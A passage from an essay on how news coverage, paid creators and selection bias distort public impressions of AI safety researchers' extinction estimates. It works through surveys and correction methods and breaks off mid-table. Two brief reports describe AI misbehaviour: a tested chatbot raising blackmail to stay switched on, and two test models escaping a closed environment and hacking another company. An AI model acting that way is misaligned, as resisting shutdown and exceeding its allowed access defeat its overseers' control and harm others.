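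Counts of articles give a different impression. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used a language model to find 16,312 articles that described harm from AI and to sort the harms into categories.

| Kind of harm | Share of articles about harms |
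|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction or loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

These percentages leave out articles that mentioned no harm. Fewer than 3% of the full sample of 42,853 articles on AI mentioned an existential risk, some perhaps only in passing. The language model made mistakes, but even if it missed three in ten of the relevant articles, the true share would be only about 4%.

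The complaint in *Nature* could still have been fair for the summer of 2023, since an average over almost three years hides a short burst of attention. The sample also leaves out most paywalled articles and ends long before September 2026, when extinction was in the headlines again. A magazine cover may also shape opinion more than a hundred short items about chatbots.

Coverage of AI risk varies with an outlet's politics. In the same sample, 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles about harms mentioned existential risks, compared with 6.8% of left-leaning outlets'. A companion study of American news, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), found that when right-leaning outlets wrote about unsafe AI systems, they concentrated on AI that might become powerful enough to wipe out humanity. Left-leaning outlets wrote about AI that doesn't work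 well enough, such as chatbots with weak safeguards.

Researchers disagree about the overall tone of AI news. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI as an economic story. More recently, *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) identified a "cautionary bias" in North American coverage, based on 12,924 articles from 12 sources. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American newspapers, also found a cautious tone, except in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools.

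Coverage can be cautious without implying a high p(doom), though. *Disappointment or hype?* attributes the newspapers' caution to their focus on everyday uses and current effects rather than speculation about the future. An article about a hospital's unreliable diagnostic software would make AI news more negative, but readers wouldn't learn from it how many researchers expect extinction.

### Headlines and clicks

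The best experimental evidence on negative wording comes from Upworthy, an American website known for clickbait. It showed different visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, with 53,699 headlines that visitors saw 205 million times. In a headline of average length, each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

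These changes are relative to an average click rate of only 1.39%, so if 10,000 people saw a headline, one more negative word would bring in about 142 clicks instead of 139.

An editor could hardly notice the effect of one negative word in a single test. The average headline in the experiments received about 52 clicks, so an extra negative word added about one click, while chance would typically move the count by about seven in either direction. An editor who always kept the headline with the most clicks would mostly be choosing on luck or other differences in wording.

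However, counting words could understate the effect of a negative angle. In one experiment, two headlines advertised the same story. The one that asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss received more than four times as many clicks as the one that asked them to sacrifice 12 minutes for the troops. Headlines about AI safety can also differ by more than one word, as "Researchers debate AI safety" and "Researcher says AI could kill us all" do.

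In these experiments, words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, though Robertson and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. If this holds for news about AI, a sad story about people who lost their jobs to a chatbot might get more clicks than a frightening one about extinction.

Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy data, reported that 22% of the tests might not have assigned headlines to visitors at random, probably because of a fault in how the website stored its pages. Robertson and colleagues got nearly identical findings when they left out the suspect tests. A separate study of 24,333 pairs of headlines also found that negative emotion words increased clicks, and that result held without the suspect tests too.

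The effect may be larger when a headline also mentions a social group. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* reports that, among 43,932 Upworthy headlines, those that combined negative language with language about group identity had a 9.9% higher click rate. Stories that set "doomers" against technology billionaires use both kinds of language.

But editors don't simply publish whatever gets clicks. Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones, and *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that most of about two million science news articles were positive in tone.

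The Upworthy experiments compared ways of advertising the same story, so they don't show which expert an editor would choose. A grim headline can make a moderate researcher look like a pessimist without changing who gets interviewed. Readers can partly correct for this by looking for the researcher's own estimate in the article.

### Sharing and repeat invitations

Fear may matter more for sharing than for clicking. Robertson and colleagues note that earlier studies linked fear and anger to sharing, and that emotional language had noticeably larger effects in studies of sharing than in their own study of clicking. They suggest that people click in private but share in front of others, where they also think about their reputation and which group they belong to. That may help explain how a post like Jacob Coxon's could spread so widely.

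Most of the studies of sharing only observed what people did, so they can't separate the effect of alarming words from the effect of alarming events. If an AI system causes an accident, posts about it will be both frightening and popular. Sharing also differs from clicking, and people share only a fraction of what they read, so popularity on social networks is a poor guide to what most readers want.

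When a speaker has done well once, journalists tend to come back. In the Reuters Institute's count of news mentions of 300 leading academics, the ten most mentioned in each country received at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half received none. Being cited often by other researchers did not predict more news mentions. A journalist explained that once broadcasters find someone who "has got a plausible manner and speaks well", they stick with that person, perhaps for too long. Looking for new sources takes time, and they may not say anything usable. Some reporters admitted to reusing quotations from other outlets, so quotations from one interview can appear in several articles.

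Inviting the same guests repeatedly makes the public picture less reliable even if journalists have no preference for pessimists. If they picked ten regular guests at random from a group like the safety leaders at the 2026 summit, where 15% put the risk at 70% or more, there would be about a one in five chance of picking none of those pessimists and about the same chance of picking at least three. The public might then hear from those ten people for years and conclude, only because of chance in the original selection, that the field was much calmer or much gloomier than it is.

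If the media favor pessimists at the start, repeat bookings will preserve that preference. A producer who books a guest because of ten earlier appearances is relying on ten earlier producers, some of whom were relying on each other. Readers who use the news to judge what people in a field think should therefore count each person once, however often they appear.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. The letter offers a rare chance to compare press coverage of a warning with what the people behind it believed.

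The press remembered the letter for its famous signatories and its most alarming passages. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, described it as signed by Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and other "tech luminaries", who had warned of "potentially catastrophic effects on society". New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2023) called it a demand for "an immediate halt to AI development", although the letter would have let most AI companies and researchers continue their work.

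In *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked less famous signatories why they had signed the letter. They emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" that parts of the letter describe.

Some signatories did not like the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but valued it as a public statement by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, also a computer scientist, thought the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the main signatories to attract attention. Others wanted to spur regulators to act, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. Their worries included misinformation,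 fraud, job losses, people's emotional attachment to chatbots and the growing power of a few companies.

A few were very worried about extinction. One, the software researcher James Koppel, argued that nobody should develop powerful AI if there is even a 1% chance that it would wipe out humanity. A person can hold that view with a p(doom) of 1%, so even signing out of worry about extinction doesn't show that the signatory thinks it likely.

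*Wired* reported the students' findings and concluded, as quoted in a summary by MIT News, that "relatively few" signatories were worried about a looming threat to humanity, despite the letter's public reception. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 37 people out of 50,000. About three-quarters of those emailed did not contribute, and signatories annoyed at being described as prophets of doom had an extra reason to reply. The students acknowledged the sampling bias and did not ask anyone for a p(doom). Many of the signatories also worked outside AI safety, so their views can't be taken to represent the field's.

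Still, the study shows how easy it is to misjudge the people who sign any open letter. A reader who counted every signatory as a pessimist would have been wrong about most of the people the students heard from. The organisers wanted as many signatures as possible, so they asked for something that people with different worries could all support. The press then focused on a few well-known signatories and the most dramatic worry.

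Two months later, Altman and other leading figures who had not signed the first letter signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction was the only AI risk it mentioned, so nobody could have signed it mainly out of concern about misinformation. But signing it, like signing the first letter, is compatible with a low p(doom), since people who think nuclear war is unlikely also want governments to prevent it.

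### Recruiting online creators

By 2026 some groups that fear extinction were seeking public attention themselves instead of waiting for journalists to contact them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an event in Berkeley at the end of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who make online videos. About a dozen creators took part, including former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about romance novels. At least 60% of what they published during the programme had to be about AI's effects on society, which could be workplace automation or catastrophe.

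The groups had hardly any audience for their message, so they paid creators who had audiences and needed material. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them.

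Changing one word in a YouTube video's title can apparently greatly increase its audience. Drew Spartz, whose channel covers AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot raised blackmail as a way to stay switched on. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail buried in Anthropic's paper. It then received 10 million views. This was not a controlled experiment, and Spartz probably wouldn't have told the story if the new title had failed, but anyone who hears it can see the incentive to use more alarming titles.

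It is harder to say that the public wanted videos about extinction. In research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, people ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that this was true in every demographic group. People may still click on videos about extinction while worrying more about their jobs.

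Sponsorship doesn't always produce a pessimistic speaker either. Hank Green, who presents *SciShow*, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposite view seriously. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows in Berkeley, mainly makes videos about work. Some organisations also drop people who make extreme statements. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him to run its public engagement, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

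The industry's supporters have money for publicity too. Leading the Future, a network of political campaign groups backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer. The Future of Life Institute's media budget is $1.2 million a year. The two sums aren't directly comparable, since one pays for election campaigns and the other for videos, and both sides have other donors. But given these sums, it is hard to argue that only pessimists can afford publicity.

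For a reader who wants to know what safety researchers believe, the main problem with sponsored videos is that more people repeat a view without adding evidence. If twenty creators repeat a warning they learned from three researchers at the same event, the reader has still heard from only three researchers.

### Which way the media lean

AI news as a whole and the p(doom) estimates that appear in it may well be biased in opposite directions. Most coverage consists of company statements and product news, which make AI look less dangerous than many safety researchers think it is. But readers who want to know how likely researchers think extinction is have to rely on the small share of stories that discuss it, and that is where a preference for alarming speakers would mislead them most.

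Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles about AI, of which 28 discuss extinction, and each of the 28 quotes one safety researcher's p(doom). A quarter of all safety researchers put it at 60% and the rest at 10%, for a mean of 22.5%. If half of the quoted researchers are at 60%, readers see a mean of 35%. The other 972 articles don't change that mean, however optimistic they are, because they don't quote a p(doom).

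In this example, a safety researcher at 60% is three times as likely to be quoted as one at 10%. The evidence for a preference that large is mostly anecdotal and includes a magazine cover, the treatment of one open letter and a retitled video. The headline experiments found much smaller effects of a different kind. Company publicity and the media's search for calm critics could reduce or cancel the preference.

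Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily. They could list everyone whom major outlets quoted about extinction over a year, ask these people and a random sample of their colleagues for their p(doom) in confidence, and compare the answers. Without such a test, a correction could reasonably assume that a pessimist is somewhere between slightly less likely and three times as likely as a less pessimistic colleague to be picked for a story about extinction. That range is a judgement, and it leans towards pessimists because reporters writing about extinction need to quote someone who takes it seriously.

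## Correcting the public distribution of views, with a worked example

If readers know how much more often pessimists reach the public than their calmer colleagues do, they can estimate the views of the whole field from the views they hear in public. The arithmetic is easy, but finding out how often people with each view speak is much harder, and so is allowing for people who never speak.

### An invented field of 1,000 researchers

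This example uses invented numbers. The field has 1,000 researchers who hold four views. The speaking rate, the share of researchers with a given view who state it publicly, rises with p(doom).

| p(doom) | Researchers | Speaking rate | Speakers | Appearances per speaker | Total appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 1% | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 10% | 300 | 2% | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 30% | 200 | 5% | 10 | 2 | 20 |
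| 80% | 100 | 25% | 25 | 4 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 4.5% | 45 | | 130 |

The median researcher in this field puts p(doom) at 10%, and the mean is 17.8%. Among the 45 who speak publicly, the median is 80% and the mean is 52.6%. The most pessimistic speakers also get the most invitations, so the average p(doom) across all appearances is 66.7%. A tenth of the field accounts for more than three-quarters of those appearances.

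Silence isn't a sign of calm in this field, since 75 of the 100 researchers at 80% never say so in public.

### Inverse weighting

Inverse weighting corrects a biased sample by counting each observed person as one divided by the chance of observing such a person. If only one in 100 researchers with a certain view speaks, each speaker with that view stands for 100 researchers. As a formula,

estimated mean = [sum of (p ÷ s)] ÷ [sum of (1 ÷ s)]

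where p is a speaker's p(doom), s is the speaking rate for people with that view, and both sums run over all the speakers.

To apply the correction, we divide 1 by each speaking rate to get the weights. We then multiply each weight by the number of speakers to get the number of researchers they stand for, and multiply that number by their p(doom).

| p(doom) | Speakers | Weight | Researchers they stand for | Researchers × p(doom) |
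|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 100 | 400 | 8 |
| 10% | 6 | 50 | 300 | 30 |
| 30% | 10 | 20 | 200 | 60 |
| 80% | 25 | 4 | 100 | 80 |
| All | 45 | | 1,000 | 178 |

Dividing 178 by 1,000 gives 17.8%, the true mean. The fourth column is the original field, so it also gives the true median of 10%.

The reader only needs the ratios between the speaking rates, because doubling every rate would halve every weight and leave the estimated mean unchanged. Judging that one group speaks five times as often as another is easier than knowing that exactly 1% of a group speaks.

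To correct for repeat bookings as well, these weights should apply to people rather than appearances. Applying them to all 130 appearances would give a mean of 31.9%, because each speaker at 80% would count four times.

### How errors in the speaking rates change the result

In practice, the reader has to guess the speaking rates. Suppose a reader sees the same 45 speakers and gets three of the rates right, but misjudges how often the most pessimistic researchers speak.

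| Assumed speaking rate at 80% | Weight | Implied researchers at 80% | Estimated mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50 | 14.5% |
| 25% (correct) | 4 | 100 | 17.8% |
| 10% | 10 | 250 | 25.9% |

The estimated median is 10% in all three cases, so it is the safer figure for a reader who is mainly unsure about the pessimists. But it is sensitive to errors about the calmest group. If the reader assumes 0.5% of that group speak instead of 1%, its four speakers represent 800 people, and the median drops to 2%.

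Knowing the size of the field helps a little. Someone who assumes a 50% speaking rate for the gloomiest group will calculate a total of only 950 researchers, and can tell that something is wrong if they know the field has 1,000. But they could make up the difference by adding 50 people to the calmest group, which would lower the estimate to 13.9%, even further from the truth.

Chance also affects the estimate, because so few calm researchers speak. Even if we knew the speaking rates exactly, the estimate would have been 16.4% if five of them had spoken instead of four, and 19.6% if only three had.

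The ratios for real safety researchers are much less certain than those in the example. A pessimist might be two to five times as likely as a calmer colleague to want to speak and between half and twice as free to do so, and journalists might be roughly one to three times as likely to pick the pessimist. Multiplied together, these ranges give an overall ratio between about 1 and 30. If the true ratio is 1 for every group, the 45 speakers represent their field fairly and its mean is 52.6%. The example's ratio of 25 between the gloomiest and calmest groups is near the top of the range.

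The best way to measure speaking rates would be to survey the whole field and see which respondents speak publicly. But that survey would also measure the field's p(doom), making the correction unnecessary. Inverse weighting is therefore most useful between surveys, when a reader can apply the last survey's rates to new public statements, provided that the reasons for speaking haven't changed.

### Researchers who can never speak

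Suppose the invented field has another 1,000 researchers who can never speak publicly, perhaps because of their contracts. Their speaking rate is zero, so their inverse weight is undefined, and no speaker can represent them. Inverse weighting therefore recovers only the views of the first 1,000.

Without further information, the mean for the 2,000 could be anywhere from 8.9%, if all the silent researchers put the risk at 0%, to 58.9%, if they all put it at 100%.

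The economist Charles Manski has spent decades studying such ranges. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes the approach as partial identification, which means that the data and the assumptions narrow an answer to a range but not to a single number. If a share w of a group is observable and has a mean of m, and every answer lies between 0 and 1, then

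w × m ≤ mean of the whole group ≤ w × m + (1 − w)

The width of the range is 1 − w, the share of people whose answers are missing. Half the people in the invented field are silent, so the range is 50 percentage points wide.

The same reasoning applies to the share of researchers with a particular view. Among those who can speak, 70% put the risk at 10% or less, but across the whole field that share could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. The median estimate hardly moved when the reader misjudged the pessimists' speaking rate, but now it could be anywhere from 1% to 90%.

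Hearing from more people of the kind who already speak would not narrow the range. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which a larger sample can't fix. If the field had two million researchers and half of them could never speak, the range would still be 50 points wide.

Many researchers find such ranges too wide to be useful. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but Cochran later gave it less emphasis because the ranges were so wide. About one in seven of the people invited answered the AI Impacts survey, so without any assumptions about the others, the range for AI researchers' mean p(doom) would be about 86 points wide.

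The usual way to avoid a wide range is to assume that answers are missing at random, so that silent people have the same views as those who speak. In the invented field, this assumption would give 17.8% again. Manski considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It would be especially doubtful for frontier labs, because people choose their employers partly for their views on AI, and the employers then restrict what staff can say.

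A reader can also choose an assumption between these extremes. Assuming that the silent researchers' mean is between half and twice that of the others narrows the range for the whole field to between 13.4% and 26.7%. But stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. *Inference with imputed data* likewise warns that there is "no panacea for missing data". Starting with the widest range lets people who disagree about the silent researchers at least agree on the arithmetic and see which assumption divides them.

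Comparing different groups can also narrow the range. Suppose that 80% of the staff at one lab can speak and their mean p(doom) is 20%, so the mean for the whole lab is between 16% and 36%. At another lab, only half can speak and their mean is 50%, so the whole lab's mean is between 25% and 75%. If both labs have the same mean, it must fall within both ranges, so it is between 25% and 36%. The second lab's range is wider, but it still raises the lower limit by nine points. Manski gives a similar example with patients of different doctors. The assumption of equal means may be reasonable for patients who end up with one doctor or another by chance, but it is hard to believe for two AI labs with different reputations for caution.

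### Modelling who speaks

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a way to correct for selection by modelling how it happens. A typical use is to estimate what everyone in a population could earn when only workers' wages are observable. People who would earn little may be less likely to take a job, so workers' average wage is a poor guide to what the others would earn.

The correction has two stages. The first estimates each person's chance of being observed from characteristics such as age and education. The second estimates wages with an added term for that chance. Applied to p(doom), the simplest version, in which everyone has the same measured chance of speaking, is

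speakers' mean = field's mean + ρ × σ × λ

Here σ is the standard deviation of p(doom) in the field, and λ grows as speaking becomes rarer. The correlation between the unmeasured reasons for speaking and the unmeasured reasons for pessimism is ρ. If pessimists are no more likely to speak than others, ρ is zero and the speakers' views need no correction.

In the original field of 1,000, σ is about 23 points, and λ is about 2.1 because 4.5% of researchers speak. The field's estimated mean would be about 28% if ρ were 0.5 and about 9% if ρ were 0.9. Recovering the true mean of 17.8% requires a ρ of about 0.7, but we can't determine ρ from the speakers' average.

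Analysts can estimate ρ if they have other information about both the speakers and the silent researchers, but this requires more assumptions. The standard version assumes that the unmeasured influences are normally distributed. The invented field is far from a normal distribution, with most people near the bottom and a cluster at 80%.

A reliable estimate usually also needs a variable that affects whether people speak but is otherwise unrelated to what they believe. Living near a television studio might qualify. An employer's rules on interviews seem more promising because they have a larger effect on who speaks, but pessimists may be more or less willing than others to work for a strict employer, which would bias the estimate.

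The model has to estimate the views of the 1,000 researchers who can never speak by extrapolating from people who sometimes do. It can replace the range of 8.9% to 58.9% with a single number, but all of the extra precision comes from its assumptions.

### Following up people who did not answer

A better solution is to obtain some of the missing views. In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed drawing a second random sample from the people who had not answered a survey, and trying much harder to reach them. The survey team then uses their answers to represent all the nonrespondents.

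Suppose a team invites 400 of the 2,000 researchers in the larger invented field, chosen at random, and 100 of them answer, with a mean p(doom) of 30%. The team picks 60 of the other 300 at random and persuades all 60 to answer. Their mean is 15%. The estimate for the field is then

(100 × 30% + 300 × 15%) ÷ 400 = 18.75%

*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Herbert Smith, 2009) reports a large test of this method among nurses in California and Pennsylvania. Only 27% of the Californians and 39% of the Pennsylvanians answered the first survey. The team then chose 1,300 nonrespondents at random, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from 91%.

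The nonrespondents differed from the people who had answered the first time. In California, 10.6% of the nonrespondents were men, compared with 6% of the first group. But the two groups gave their hospitals the same average rating. So a low response rate doesn't always distort a survey's results, although the team needed the second survey to find out that it hadn't distorted these ratings. Reweighting the first answers by sex and race would have made the sample look more representative without showing whether the nonrespondents had different opinions.

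The nurses' survey also avoided a problem that could affect surveys of AI labs. The team considered choosing hospitals first and then nurses within them, but feared some hospitals would refuse, so it wrote to nurses directly. The 2021 survey of AI risk researchers reached five organisations through representatives, who passed it on to their colleagues. DeepMind was one of the five, but according to *Existential risk from AI survey results*, no respondent named it as their employer.

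Follow-up fails when the second sample doesn't answer either. Tom Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, describes how a major American survey followed up with a random half of its temporary nonrespondents and counted their answers double. The resulting response rate of about 70% is high by current standards, but without further assumptions it would still leave a range 30 points wide. The same report mentions two other surveys that got answers from only 40% of their second samples. Using that 40% to represent all the nonrespondents again requires assuming that people who didn't answer resemble those who did.

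The second attempt also has to differ from the first. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, a paper on business surveys, warns that follow-up with unchanged methods may bring few benefits besides lower costs. If an engineer ignored a survey because she was afraid of her employer, she would probably ignore a reminder too, but she might answer one question from a sender she trusts.

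### Guaranteeing anonymity

In an anonymous survey, even the organisers can't connect an answer to a name. For example, they could send every invited researcher the same link and collect no names, email addresses or exact job titles. A confidential survey offers less protection, because its organisers know who said what but promise not to tell.

Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey was closer to the second kind, since he removed respondents' names before publishing their answers. Some answers were extreme. One respondent answered 98% and 96% to the two questions, while another answered about 2% to both. But the published data included the employers that people had named. In a small organisation, colleagues may be able to identify someone from their employer, type of work and a distinctive comment.

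Collecting less information protects respondents better but makes the results harder to interpret. MIRI staff in that survey gave a mean answer of 80% to the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, compared with about 21% for OpenAI staff. Without the employers' names, readers could not have seen how much the overall result depended on the number of MIRI employees who answered.

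People can also have reasons to understate their fears in an anonymous survey. One participant in the discussion recalled feeling uneasy about giving probabilities of around 65% in a 2020 survey they believed was anonymous, because high answers might make the whole community look weird. They gave their real views anyway, but others may not have.

Anonymous answers may also persuade fewer readers. One commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the report of the 2026 summit survey, put little credence in anonymous AI safety "experts". Readers also can't check the expertise of people they can't identify. An independent organisation could check people's jobs before giving them access to the survey, then store their answers separately from their identities. Lab employees would still have to believe that the two were kept separate.

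### List experiments

A list experiment measures how common a sensitive view is without asking anyone to state it. The survey team randomly splits people into two groups. One group sees, for example, three harmless statements, and each person reports only how many are true of them. The other group does the same with a list that also includes a sensitive statement. Subtracting the first group's average from the second group's gives the share of people the sensitive statement is true of.

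For lab staff, the harmless statements could be about commuting, hobbies and previous jobs, and the sensitive one could be "I think AI will probably cause a catastrophe." If the average count is 1.40 in the first half and 1.55 in the second, about 15% of staff hold that view. *The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (2023) used the same method to estimate how many people in couples had intended to break up.

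The method works only if people report their counts honestly. Someone for whom all four statements are true would reveal the sensitive view by answering "four", so they may say "three" instead. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) discusses this misreporting and two other possible problems: the groups may not be random, and the sensitive statement may change how people respond to the harmless ones. It proposes a method that estimates misreporting instead of assuming there is none, but this requires at least three harmless questions and a more complicated model.

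Different groups may also hide opposite views, a problem that *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) examines. Staff at most labs may prefer to hide their alarm, and some at a company known for its warnings may prefer to hide their optimism. If equal numbers do each, a direct question could give the right total even though many answers are false. A list experiment would then give the same total, and the survey team might wrongly conclude that everyone had answered honestly.

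List experiments are also imprecise, because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. With 1,000 people, the estimate of 15% would have a margin of error of about 11 points, compared with about 2 for a direct question. With 100 people, the margin would be about 35 points, which makes the method almost useless for a single lab's safety team. Each list also gives only the share of people who agree with one statement, so estimating the mean p(doom) would take several lists with different thresholds.

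### Asking people about their colleagues

Researchers who can't or won't answer a survey may have told their colleagues what they think. A survey can therefore ask people for their own view and then for their estimate of the average view in their group. For example, a former lab employee could estimate the median p(doom) of their old team. Unlike the other three methods, this one can provide some information about people who will never take part.

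Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on their own opinions and what they thought the alignment community's were. The respondents predicted very well which research directions their colleagues found promising. But most did not expect AGI within five years and wrongly thought that the community did. If researchers make a similar mistake about p(doom), their estimates of colleagues' views would make the field look more alarmed than it is.

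A survey on another speculative subject found an error in the opposite direction. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts how likely it was that a computer system capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040. The AI research and policy experts predicted, on average, that their group's median would be 32%, but it was 50%. The philosophers and other academics predicted 33%, close to their actual median of 35%. The seven professional forecasters predicted 30%, twice their actual median of 15%.

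Social pressure could explain why the AI experts guessed too low, if people who expect digital minds soon tend to keep quiet about it. Caviola and Saad also mention that people with such expectations may have been more likely to take the survey. In that case the experts' guesses may have been accurate for their profession but too low for the people who answered. The same could be true of the alignment researchers, almost all of whom Berg and colleagues recruited through a post on LessWrong.

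The selection effect that the survey is meant to correct may also bias researchers' estimates of their colleagues' views, because researchers learn about their field partly from podcasts, articles and conference talks. If researchers in the invented field know their colleagues' views only from the 45 public speakers, they will estimate a mean of 52.6%, and asking all 1,000 of them will not correct the error. Their estimates are more useful when they are about people they work with every day, and when the survey also asks how they know those people's views.

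A good survey of safety researchers would combine these methods. It would start with a random sample, protect people's identities and follow up with those who did not answer. The surveyors could use a list experiment to check whether respondents as a group answered frankly, and could ask close colleagues to roughly estimate the views of anyone who still had not responded.

### A checklist for a single quotation

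Most readers will never have such a survey and will see one quotation at a time. An alarming example is Paul Christiano's warning in Axios that "most people could die" if humanity loses control of superintelligence. A reassuring one is a Responsible AI UK headline about whether AI researchers fear an existential threat, which includes the words "Our survey suggests not."

1. Look for conditions and time limits. Christiano's warning depends on an "if", so it isn't an overall p(doom).
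2. Find the question behind the answer. The reassuring headline rests on people's greatest worry about AI, not on a probability of extinction.
3. Name the group that the quotation is supposed to represent.
4. Consider how likely someone with the opposite view would have been to reach the public. In the invented field, a speaker at 80% stands for 4 researchers and a speaker at 2% stands for 100. Try several ratios, including one that favours calm speakers, and distrust any conclusion that depends on a single guess.
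5. Check whether the speaker is new or a repeat guest.
6. Ask who could not speak or did not answer. If they make up half of the group, even a perfect record of everyone else's p(doom) leaves a range of 50 points for the mean.

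## Testing the correction against lab employees who spoke out in 2026

When lab employees find it easier to speak, the public should hear calmer views if the frontier labs had been hiding a calm majority, and more alarm if they had been hiding frightened people. Some employees did find it easier to speak in 2026, because an employer can't easily punish someone it couldn't replace. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, explains that the best researchers are so scarce that pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies mostly let them argue about AI on social media as they like.

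An ordinary engineer has much less of this freedom. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and in November Google DeepMind's staff were still disputing their lifetime ban on criticism. Some employees may also have sounded more alarmed after July because they had become more alarmed, rather than because they had stopped hiding it. That month OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a closed environment and hacked another company.

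### The July statement

On 28 July 2026, less than a week after that disclosure, employees of several frontier labs published Pacing the Frontier (2026). The signers warn that once AI automates AI research, progress may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask only that the US government support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

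Granting this request would not slow anything down. The signers want a way to slow AI development in case it is needed, and Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that they did not ask anyone to pause or stop. ABC7 Los Angeles' headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), misreported this as a demand to slow down.

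The list had 1,134 names on its first day. By about 30 July it had more than 1,290, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, put the total at over 1,300 in September. So most signers had joined before the public saw the statement. If their example had emboldened many silent colleagues, the list should have grown faster afterwards.

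Some of the most powerful people in the industry signed the statement, including Dario Amodei and several other co-founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Employees of those two companies who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer's official position.

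Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Some may have worked at Google or Meta, which had not endorsed the statement, and others may have feared strangers online more than their managers. But nearly a quarter of the signers wanted anonymity for a request this mild, so the unwritten rules about public speech probably still mattered.

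About 6% of the signers added a personal comment, and the tone varied widely. Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, compared AI to electricity and wanted people to be "intentional about how it is introduced". Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, considered a US-backed effort vital to the liberties of the free world. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow it down. All three supported the same request, so a reader can't infer a signer's p(doom) from the signature alone. The 2023 pause letter had also attracted people with very different worries.

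### What share of staff signed

Comparing the first day's signatures with published headcounts shows roughly what share of employees took part. The table also shows how many current staff had signed a much more demanding statement in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The October numbers come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025).

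| Employer | Signed the call for a ban | Signed the July statement | Approximate staff | Share who signed in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
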